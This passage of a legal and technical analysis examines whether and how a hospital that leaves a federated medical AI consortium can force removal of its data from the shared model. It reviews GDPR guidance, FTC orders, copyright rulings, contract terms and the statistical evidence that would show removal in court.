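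The argument about tokens is weak. A letter on a hard disk is also stored as meaningless fragments, and the test is whether someone can put them back together. If a model reliably completes a patient's name with the right diagnosis, it has learned something about that patient as well as about language. The argument about effort is stronger, but it is more convincing for outsiders than for Hospital A, which may have the weights on its own server and staff who know the patient's name.

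Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, took a different position in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even in mathematical form. A regulator should treat a model as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, and that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. The regulator has to consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

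The EDPB's view partly overlaps with Hamburg's, since some models would pass as anonymous. But regulators have to decide case by case, and the operator has to supply evidence of anonymity rather than merely assert it. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority had already moved in this direction in October 2024. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, describes the authority's view that people may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to represent data.

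The EDPB's opinion is a safer guide for the hospitals than the Hamburg paper, because national regulators are supposed to take it into account when they investigate. The Hamburg paper was meant to stimulate debate and covers only language models. Neither document is a court ruling, and the EDPB's opinion leaves out the extra rules for health data, which apply to all of E's records.

The EDPB's test also limits what a patient can demand. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its use, even if the operator trained it unlawfully, so the operator may keep any improvement that came from the patient's data. Data-protection law covers the data's influence on a model only when information about identifiable people is still in the weights.

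### When the operator should retrain

If a model contains personal data and the controller still has the training data, the CNIL advises the controller to consider retraining the model whenever this isn't disproportionate. The decision depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure could do.

Both considerations favour retraining the hospitals' diagnostic model, because the data is medical and the model is small enough to retrain cheaply. An operator that had used the letters to pretrain a very large language model would have a stronger case for refusing.

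The operator can handle several patients' requests in one periodic retraining run. The GDPR normally allows a month to respond, and up to two more for complex or numerous requests, so retraining every three months might be acceptable if the operator can justify the extension. The operator should then send the new version to its users, and may need a contract that bars them from using old ones. This is one of the few official documents to cover the copies on other hospitals' servers.

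The CNIL announced its final recommendations on people's rights in *AI and GDPR* (2025). According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, they keep periodic retraining and the duty to provide updated versions. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts other measures, such as filters on the model's outputs. A French patient may therefore have to settle for suppression, but only after the operator has shown why it can't reasonably retrain.

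The CNIL's guidance also holds users responsible, not the provider, if they enter details about a patient and the model infers the illness from general patterns. The provider is responsible if the answer comes from memorised data. The results on near-duplicates and guessing suggest that it may be hard to tell which has happened.

The EDPB is more cautious about unlearning. It describes techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" as safeguards beyond the legal minimum, and doesn't say that using one satisfies Article 17. If a regulator finds that an operator broke the law, it can order the operator to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem, as well as the cost, the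 amount of data and the risk to the people concerned.

Some newer guidance doesn't settle the hospitals' case. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, covers data that companies collect from the internet but not an organisation's own data. Britain's Information Commission published expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026. They cover people's rights and personal data in models, according to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, but they grew out of the regulator's work with the largest model providers.

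### The proposed change to EU law

The EU is considering changes to these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The package is not yet law. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick, and the two sides then have to negotiate.

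Part of the proposal covers health data and other sensitive information that ends up in a model by accident. The European Commission's original text, quoted by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), would require a controller that finds such data in its training set or model to remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the controller could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other people (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's explanation that this exception could apply where removing memorised data "would require re-engineering" the model. An operator might then argue that it can suppress the data instead of removing it because removal would require retraining.

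The governments' version seems stricter because, according to KIberblick, it would let an operator rely on suppression only if deletion were technically impossible. Retraining a model without a given record is nearly always technically possible if the operator still has the rest of the data, so the choice between the two wordings could decide many cases.

Neither version would help hospitals A to E much, because the exception covers sensitive data that a developer tried to avoid. The hospitals collected medical records deliberately, so they need another legal basis, such as consent or research.

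A new Article 88bis would also confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interest" to use personal data for AI without asking for consent. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this makes such use automatically lawful and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing ones. According to KIberblick, companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's. On either reading, E's patient would keep the existing right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, but the change could make it harder for the patient to show that the original training was unlawful.

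Another amendment could matter more to the hospitals. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people behind it, unless the recipient works on someone else's behalf. An independent operator that received only coded records might therefore be able to refuse a patient's request, while one that trained the model as the hospitals' processor could not.

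### California's definition

California's privacy law can apply to a model's weights. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main privacy law to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output it.

Like the EDPB's test, this one depends on what someone can get out of the system. It also makes it hard for a company to argue, as the Hamburg authority did, that weights can never contain personal data. But the amendment changes a definition and doesn't say how to delete information from a model. Retraining would presumably be enough if the new model couldn't output the information. It's less clear whether a filter would be enough, because the model behind it could still produce the information.

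The amendment would rarely help a hospital patient anyway. California's privacy law generally covers for-profit businesses and excludes medical information that health-privacy laws already regulate. HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, lets patients see their records and ask for corrections but gives them no general right to have those records deleted. A user of a commercial fitness app may therefore have a stronger claim to have their data removed from a model than a patient of hospital E.

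### Orders to destroy whole models

The clearest examples of legally required removal come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its order against Everalbum in 2021 is especially relevant because some of the people affected had left. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, although it had promised to delete them. It had also used users' photos to develop facial recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete three things:

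- photos and videos from users who had deactivated their accounts
- face embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a face, for users who had not expressly agreed to their use
- any models or algorithms that the company had developed, even partly, with Ever users' photos or videos

The last requirement, to delete the whole model, avoided most of the technical problems of unlearning, because nobody had to work out how much a particular user had affected the weights. The order didn't prevent the company from training a new model on data it was entitled to use.

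As proof of compliance, Everalbum had to give the FTC written statements, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the material. It did not have to submit to a membership test or provide a cryptographic proof. A sworn statement is weaker evidence about the model than a proof of retraining, but a false one exposes the company and its staff to serious penalties. Sworn statements also cover files and copies that no test of the model could reveal.

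The FTC has imposed similar requirements on companies besides Everalbum. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with children's data collected without proper parental consent. A 2023 order went further by requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid both to delete images from its facial recognition system, along with any models derived from them, and to instruct other companies that had received the images to do the same.

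Hospital E can't demand an order like this. Only the FTC can enforce the statute behind these orders, and it sought them in response to alleged wrongdoing, whereas E gave its data to the operator willingly. E might persuade the agency to investigate if the operator had promised to remove departing members' data and then kept it. But most of these orders were settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide the limits of the FTC's power to order models destroyed.

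### Copyright in a model's weights

Copyright can belong to an organisation, which makes it more useful to E than data-protection law. But it protects the way someone expresses a fact, not the fact itself. E may own copyright in the text of longer discharge letters, if they are original enough, but it doesn't own the fact that a patient had pneumonia or a potassium level of 4.5. Copyright is therefore unlikely to help with a diagnostic model trained on coded events. In the EU and Britain, E might have a separate right in the database, but it would have to show that it invested enough in compiling it and that the operator took a substantial part of it.

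Two judgments from November 2025 reached different conclusions about whether a model can be a copy of its training data. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court found that simple prompts made the models reproduce the lyrics largely word for word. The lyrics were too long and distinctive for this to be chance, so the court concluded that the models had memorised them and that their weights contained copies, even though the text was spread across numbers that expressed probabilities. A German exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers the copies needed to analyse a work, not a lasting copy in the finished model. The judgment was open to appeal.

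A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in Britain. Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must contain or have contained a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

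The two courts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Munich case involved song lyrics that the models could reproduce, whereas Getty's case didn't depend on showing that the weights stored particular photographs. A London court might take a different view of a model that recited whole letters, and the Munich court might reject a claim over letters that nobody could extract.

This makes copyright only a partial remedy for E. Shi and colleagues could extract only 1.6 per cent of the documents they tried from one FlexOlmo expert. If E got similar results, it might have a claim over a few hundred of its 20,000 letters, and over fewer if those were short and formulaic. Under the Munich reasoning, filtering the outputs would leave the unlawful copies in the weights. But the operator could comply by removing the memorised wording, and could keep what the model had learned from E's letters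 about treating patients.

In the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a large settlement left the company's models unchanged. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books and using books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 the judge ruled that the training was fair use, which American copyright law permits, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and the judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025.

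In the settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded and the copies made from them, but it didn't have to retrain or destroy any model. This follows from the earlier ruling, which left the authors' strongest remaining claim as the one about the files. Even a party that wins a large settlement may therefore not get its work removed from a model's weights.

### Contract terms on withdrawal

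Contract is the most flexible source of law for E because the parties can choose what removal means. Existing terms often cover the data but not the model. For example, programmers can ask to have their code removed from *The Stack*, a large public collection of code for training AI, and the terms of use require anyone who downloads the collection to update to the latest usable version. This extends the removal to other people's copies, which many agreements don't do, but it doesn't require them to retrain models that have already used the code.

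Some licences, including the widely used Creative Commons licences, are irrevocable. A hospital that published a dataset under one could stop offering it but could not cancel the rights of people who already had the data and were following the licence terms.

A commercial agreement can require a developer to retire trained models. When Warner Music Group settled its dispute with the music generator Suno in November 2025, the companies announced that Suno would launch new models trained on licensed music in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. This was a condition of a new partnership, not a right for Warner to leave. Retiring the old models removes their training data's influence from the service only if Suno does not use those models to build the new ones, for example by training on their outputs.

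The wording of a removal promise matters. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) quotes Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy, who warns musicians that a promise to remove their works from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them. Castle is right, but the article overstates the technical problem when it suggests that removal isn't feasible at all. An operator with the remaining data and enough money can always retrain the model without those works, and it could promise to do so.

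If E's contract says only that the operator must "delete E's data", the operator can argue that it complied by erasing the files. If the contract says nothing, E's position is probably worse. Ending a contract usually ends future duties but doesn't undo what the parties lawfully did under it, so A to D could argue that they are entitled to keep a model that all five hospitals agreed to train. The same gap can arise in a federated consortium that doesn't agree on exit terms before a member wants to leave.

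Trade-secret law may give E another claim if it shared information in confidence. The EU's trade secrets directive covers information that is secret, commercially valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Using such information in breach of a contractual limit can be unlawful, and a court can order the destruction of goods that benefit significantly from the unlawful use. E could argue that this rule covers a model trained on its data after the licence expired.

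The argument is stronger for a manufacturer's confidential process data than for ordinary medical records, which are kept secret more to protect patients than to give the hospital a commercial advantage. E would also have to show that the operator went beyond what it had agreed to. Training the model while E was a member was presumably permitted, so the dispute would be over whether using the weights after E left counts as continuing to use the secret.

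### Which kind of removal each law requires

These sources of law correspond to different senses of removal: deleting copies, removing influence, removing information and suppression.

| Source of law | Who can use it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The patient, or a regulator | Deleting copies. If the weights hold identifiable data, removing that information, usually by retraining. Suppression may be enough if retraining is disproportionate |
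| California's privacy law | Consumers, but rarely hospital patients | Deleting copies and removing information that a model can output. The status of suppression is unclear |
| FTC orders | The FTC | Deleting copies and removing influence, by destroying the whole model |
| Copyright, on the Munich view | The owner of the text | Removing memorised text from the weights as well as stopping its output |
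| Copyright, on the London view | The owner of the text or image | Nothing from weights that store no copy |
| *Bartz* settlement | The authors in the case | Deleting copies only |
| Contract | Hospital E | Whatever the parties agreed, including removing influence by retraining |
| Trade secrets | Hospital E, if it qualifies | Possibly destroying a model that benefits from unlawful use |

E would most naturally demand the model that would exist if E had never taken part, which means removing the influence of E's data. An FTC order can achieve this, but E can't bring the case, and a trade-secret claim requires unlawful use. If nobody has done anything wrong, only a contract can give E a right to retraining. Even without a contract, E's patient may be able to insist on the removal of identifiable information, but has no claim to the general medical knowledge that the model gained from their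 record.

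## What evidence would hold up in a dispute

Suppose hospital E's contract requires the operator to retrain the shared model without E's records. The operator says it has done so, but E doesn't believe it and sues. If neither side can prove what happened to the weights, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

### Who has to prove what

In a contract claim, the claimant usually has to prove that the other side broke the contract. English and American courts ask whether this is more likely than not, so E loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. E will find a breach hard to prove because nearly all the evidence is on the operator's servers.

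Some legal systems are more favorable to E. Under Article 1353 of the French Civil Code, a party that claims to have performed an obligation must prove it. If E asked a French court to order the retraining, E might only have to prove that the operator had promised to retrain the model, though a claim for damages could be harder.

Data-protection law puts the burden of proof on the operator more clearly, at least when the operator is a controller. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance with the regulation's principles. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule in 2023, after hackers had taken data on millions of people from Bulgaria's revenue agency. One of those people sued for compensation, and the Court ruled that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. If victims had to prove the measures were inadequate,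 their right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

The judgment concerned security, but its reasoning seems to apply equally well to erasure, because a patient can't see inside a model any more than inside a government network. However, the reasoning helps E's patients more than E, which has no right to erasure of its own. E is in the best position under the GDPR if it is a controller and the operator is its processor. Article 28 then requires their contract to let E carry out audits and obtain the information needed to show that the operator has met its obligations.

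A patient may also have to start a dispute before the burden of proof falls on the operator. PPC Land's *Data subjects cannot demand deletion proof, German court rules* (2025) describes a case in Lörrach in which one neighbour had filmed another. The local court ordered the defendant to delete the videos but refused to make him prove that he had. It held that Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof on controllers during a dispute but doesn't entitle anyone to evidence outside one. It added that proof of deletion would itself leave traces of the data. Other courts don't have to follow this ruling, but an operator could cite it when a patient asks for a certificate.

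Good procedures won't be enough if a case reaches court. European regulators questioned 764 controllers about erasure in 2025, and McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose* lists a dedicated team for handling requests among the good practices they found. But in the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice told national courts to examine what a controller did and the practical effects, as well as what it intended. By the same standard, even an operator with an excellent deletion team would still have to explain what happened to the model's weights.

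### What courts ask of technical evidence

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony only if the side offering it shows that it more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. Judges also use criteria from the Supreme Court case *Daubert*. RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* lists five: whether the method has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its potential error rate, the standards for using it, and its acceptance among scientists.

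E's canaries would stand up well to questions about error rates, because the random draw fixes the false positive rate in advance. Membership inference on ordinary letters is easier to challenge, because an operator could cite Zhang and colleagues' argument that nobody can measure the false positive rate without training models that never used the letters.

But a "low error rate" can mislead a judge when the test finds no leftover data. An operator could truthfully say that its test wrongly reports leftover data only 1 per cent of the time. E's lawyer should ask how often the test misses leftover data, because a test that never reports any has a false positive rate of zero.

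Forensic science shows what happens when courts don't ask about error rates. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account of how the rule changed, recalls a finding that virtually all forensic disciplines lacked any indication of their error rates and that their experts routinely overstated their conclusions. According to the official note to the amendment, quoted by Team Evidence, judges should obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and forensic experts who use subjective methods should not claim absolute certainty. An expert who has run one test on a model and found no trace of E's data should be equally reluctant to declare that the data is gone.

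These rules apply when an expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a gap when a witness who merely "pressed the button" presents AI output. For example, the operator's office manager might print a certificate from an AI auditing tool without knowing how the tool works. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 standards to such evidence and ordinarily require an expert to explain the system.

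The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. The committee declined to advance it in May 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible start more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The delay shouldn't matter much to E, which would need an expert to explain a canary test anyway. Experts must already show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

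In Germany and France, the court usually appoints the technical expert itself. This would suit the hospitals, because a neutral expert could examine the weights and the records of A to D without showing them to E. The Court of Justice leaves most rules of evidence to national law, but in the Bulgarian case it set two limits. National law can't require courts to order an expert report in every case, since a recent review by an independent authority might make one unnecessary. A court also can't treat an expert's report as automatically settling the matter.

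### How courts have supervised inspections

Copyright cases against AI developers show what an inspection might look like. In 2024, a federal magistrate judge in California adopted a protocol for examining OpenAI's training data on a computer with no network connection, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes similar conditions for ChatGPT's source code in the *New York Times* case.

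The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) gives the details for Microsoft's data in that litigation:

- Microsoft provides the data on a secured laptop in a secure room, in the form in which it ordinarily keeps it.
- The newspapers' experts can ask Microsoft to install their own software, normally with seven days' notice, and can arrange to run searches around the clock.
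- They can't copy the data into their notes, but they can write down statistics such as the number of hits and match scores.
- They can request limited print-outs for court documents. Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object.
- Only people cleared to see "attorneys' eyes only" material can take part, and they sign a log each day.

The hospitals could use nearly the same arrangement. E's expert could bring software that searches for all 20,000 of E's records and for near-duplicates, run it on the retain set, and take away only the number of matches. E's own staff would not see other hospitals' patient records.

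However, the protocol covers data but not model weights. E's expert could show that a folder contains none of E's records, but not that the operator trained the new model on that folder. If nobody kept training logs, inspecting the existing files can't recover them.

Inspections can also go wrong by accident. In November 2024, the *New York Times* and *Daily News* told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from a machine the newspapers' experts were using. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, but they had to redo work because file names and folder structure were lost. The hospitals would be safer if an independent firm ran the inspection machine.

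### A sworn statement and a benchmark score

Suppose nobody prepared for a departure. The operator's chief engineer swears that the team deleted E's files and retrained the model on the records of A to D. The operator also reports that membership inference on 500 of E's letters gives an AUC of 0.51; random guessing would give 0.50.

E's expert would first ask what the same test scored on the old model. If it scored 0.52, the test could hardly detect E's letters even when they were in the training data. The operator may also have run several tests and reported only the best result, a risk that Xue and colleagues raise. E could ask the court to order the operator to disclose every test it ran.

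The engineer's statement is harder to dismiss, because lying under oath is a crime and E's lawyer can question the engineer about details. Retraining also leaves evidence, such as bills for computing time, job logs and messages between engineers. If the operator can't document the computing time, the engineer will have trouble explaining how the retraining took place. Bills can't show which records the operator used for retraining, though.

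E has little evidence of its own. It can try to make the model reproduce a long passage from a letter that no other hospital holds, and success would be very damaging to the operator. If that fails, E can only point out that the model still performs well on E's patients, and the operator will reply that the model learned this from similar patients at A to D.

On this evidence, E would probably lose a contract claim in England or the United States. If the weights contain personal data, one of E's patients might win under the GDPR, because the operator would have to prove its case and would have only the same engineer and the same uninformative score. The evidence would not show whether the model that doctors use came from the retraining run, or whether the old weights still exist.

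### Canaries and a saved copy of the old model

Now suppose E planted 20 canaries, each with a code drawn from 100 alternatives. E also took 100 matched pairs of letters, flipped a coin to choose which letter in each pair to contribute, and kept a copy of the old model. On that copy, 14 of the 20 canaries rank first among their alternatives, and the contributed letter has the lower loss in 70 of the 100 pairs.

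If nine canaries still rank first in the new model, E has a strong case. Three or more would do so only about once in 1,000 honest removals. The operator's lawyers would therefore attack the way E set up and ran the test:

- E may have chosen the codes after seeing the model. E can answer this if it deposited a sealed list with a notary before contributing any data.
- Hospital A may have imported the invented letters. E would need to search A's records, or have told A which letters to exclude.
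- E may have altered its copy of the old model. A hash that both sides recorded at the time would settle this.
- E may have run many tests and reported only one. A written plan, deposited with the codes, would show which test E had chosen.

Suppose instead that no canary ranks first, and the contributed letter has the lower loss in 52 pairs. The operator has clearly changed something. It could have found and deleted the invented patients, but that wouldn't explain the fall from 70 pairs to 52, because the letters in those pairs are genuine.

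It is less clear whether the removal was complete. E reports leftover data if the contributed letter has the lower loss in 59 or more pairs, which would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If enough influence remained for the contributed letter to have the lower loss 70 per cent of the time, the test would detect it in about 99 per cent of cases. The detection rate falls to 62 per cent if the letter has the lower loss 60 per cent of the time, and to 24 per cent if it does so 55 per cent of the time. E has therefore nearly ruled out the possibility that the operator did nothing, but the operator could have used an approximate method that left a good deal of influence behind.

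E would still need evidence that doctors use the same model that answered its queries.

### Committed data, separate shards and logs

In the best-prepared case, each hospital committed to its records when it joined, and the operator trained four separate models on each hospital's data. It also logged every training step and published a hash of each finished model. When E leaves, the operator deletes E's four models and keeps the other 16.

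The operator can now point out that the hashes of the 16 models haven't changed since training, and that the logs show each model was trained only on the committed records of one remaining hospital. An auditor can test this by repeating the training, so E doesn't have to accept any statistical claim about what the models retain.

E's lawyers would look for ways the shards weren't really separate. The operator might have rescaled every hospital's measurements with a shared average, or started all 20 models from a model that E's data had shaped. A's committed records might include letters imported from E. If so, the parties would need to know whether the contract allowed A to keep them.

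They would also ask how much the auditor checked. If the operator secretly used E's records in one of the 16 models, an auditor who repeats the training of one randomly chosen model has a 6 per cent chance of picking that one. Repeating four raises the chance to 25 per cent. Repeating all 16 makes it certain, but the auditor has then retrained the whole shared model, and the hospitals could use the retrained version instead.

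The argument covers only what the logs record. The operator may have kept E's four models on another server, and a firm may still sell a model it distilled from all 20. No test or proof can rule out a hidden copy, so even here the court would have to rely on a sworn statement.

### Evidence of failure and evidence of success

A test can be excellent at showing that removal failed and almost useless at showing that it succeeded. To compare the two, suppose the operator removed either everything or nothing. A report of leftover data then multiplies the odds that removal failed by

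power ÷ false positive rate,

and a clean result multiplies the odds that it succeeded by

(1 − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − power).

| Test | Leftover data reported: odds of failure multiplied by | Clean result: odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary letter, with the nearly ideal reference model | 3.8 | 1.03 |
| 13 matched pairs, with the same reference | 16 | 4.8 |
| 20 canaries, each with a 10% chance of ranking first if not removed | about 320 | 1.5 |
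| 20 canaries, each with a 30% chance | about 960 | 28 |

The third test could provide very strong evidence against an operator who had removed nothing, but a clean result would add little support to an honest operator's case. The success figures are also too favorable because they ignore partial removal and the possibility that the operator deleted only the canaries.

The next table ranks the kinds of evidence by how well they can establish that removal succeeded, with the strongest first.

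| Evidence | If it goes against the operator | If it supports the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of full retraining | The operator hasn't proved its claim, but E's data may still be gone | These weights came from the agreed training on the listed records |
| Replay by an auditor | The training record is wrong, at least in part | The same, if the auditor is trustworthy and checked enough steps |
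| Internal inspection of both models | The operator probably removed little or nothing | A removal method changed the model, but some influence may remain |
| Canaries | Removal almost certainly failed, unless copies arrived another way | The canaries are gone |
| Other output tests | Anything from a hint to near-certainty, as with a long extracted letter | Often very little |
| Sworn statement | An admission would settle the case | The witness is willing to risk prosecution |

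The order of the middle rows is debatable. Canaries combined with 100 matched pairs could be more convincing than an internal inspection, especially for a type of model on which nobody has tried inspection. Surviving canaries and long extracted passages are the strongest evidence that removal failed, because an honest operator's model would almost never produce them. The sworn statement ranks last as evidence about the weights, but nothing else in the table covers hidden copies.

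### Terms to agree before training

Most of these gaps are cheap to close before training and expensive or impossible to close afterwards. An agreement between the five hospitals and the operator would need at least these terms:

1. **Commitments.** Each hospital signs a hash of its records when it joins. The operator publishes hashes of the starting weights, the settings and every model it releases. An independent firm holds each hospital's sealed canary codes and test plan.
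2. **Separable training.** The operator trains a separate shard or module for each hospital. If that costs too much accuracy, it saves the shared model before each new member joins and promises to retrain when one leaves.
3. **A register of derived models.** Anyone who fine-tunes, merges or distils the shared model records the result and accepts the same exit terms. Without this, E has no claim against a software firm it never dealt with.
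4. **Audit access.** An independent expert can inspect the data, logs and weights in a secure room, and compare the inspected model with the one in service. The clause must state that it survives the end of E's membership, which is when E will need it.
5. **A defined test.** The parties agree on the test, the threshold and both error rates.
6. **The burden of proof.** The operator has to show that it removed E's data.
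7. **A remedy.** If the operator can't show removal by a fixed date, it must retrain from new random weights under the expert's supervision and at its own expense.

The test needs the most careful drafting. Zhang and colleagues point out that "not trained on this data" is ambiguous because it doesn't settle whether the training set may contain something very similar. The clause should therefore define the comparison model as one retrained on the committed records of A to D, including any copies that A is entitled to keep.

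It could then set the thresholds at three of 20 canaries and 59 of 100 pairs. An honest operator would fail at least one of the two tests about 4.5 per cent of the time, so a failure should lead to an audit before any penalty. The expert would measure the power of both tests on the old model. If the power were below, say, 95 per cent, a clean result wouldn't count in the operator's favour.

Supervised retraining is a better remedy than damages, because it gives E what it wanted and nobody has to put a price on leftover influence. Doctors may depend on the old model during retraining, so the agreement could let them use it for a short, fixed period if withdrawing it at once would endanger patients.

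### Cost, secrecy and the privacy of logs

Hospitals A to D might object to preparing for a departure that may never happen. Keeping detailed records slows training, and separate shards can make a model less accurate. For a small diagnostic model, the computing cost is modest, and retraining under supervision would probably cost less than a week of expert testimony. A loss of accuracy is more serious because it affects patients every day. If sharding causes one, the hospitals should train the model without shards and rely on the promise to retrain.

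An operator is unlikely to promise one data supplier that it will retrain a very large language model, because retraining is expensive. E could instead insist that its letters go only into a separate module or a final fine-tuning stage that the operator can afford to repeat.

The operator may also refuse an inspection to protect its trade secrets, and hospitals A to D have a duty to protect their patients. The copyright cases show that secure rooms can address much of the trade-secret concern. To protect patients, the hospitals need a lawful basis for letting an outside expert search medical records, and they should settle it in the agreement, before any lawsuit.

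Logs are the most awkward problem, because evidence of removal can contain what E wants removed. A court may also order a company to keep them. In the *New York Times* litigation, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "invasive", and Wang replied that it would not last forever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). A district judge upheld the order in June. In October the court approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the ongoing duty as of 26 September.

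A similar order against the hospitals' operator could cover every question doctors had typed about their patients. The operator would also have a problem if it destroyed the old model at E's request and E then sued, because measuring the power of E's tests requires the old model.

Article 17 of the GDPR allows a controller to keep personal data that it needs to establish or defend a legal claim. But the operator doesn't need to keep E's records, because E has its own copies and can supply them to an expert. The operator can keep salted hashes instead, although the Lörrach court might consider even those a residue. The independent firm could hold the old model, encrypted and out of service, and destroy it on a set date after the time limit for claims has passed.
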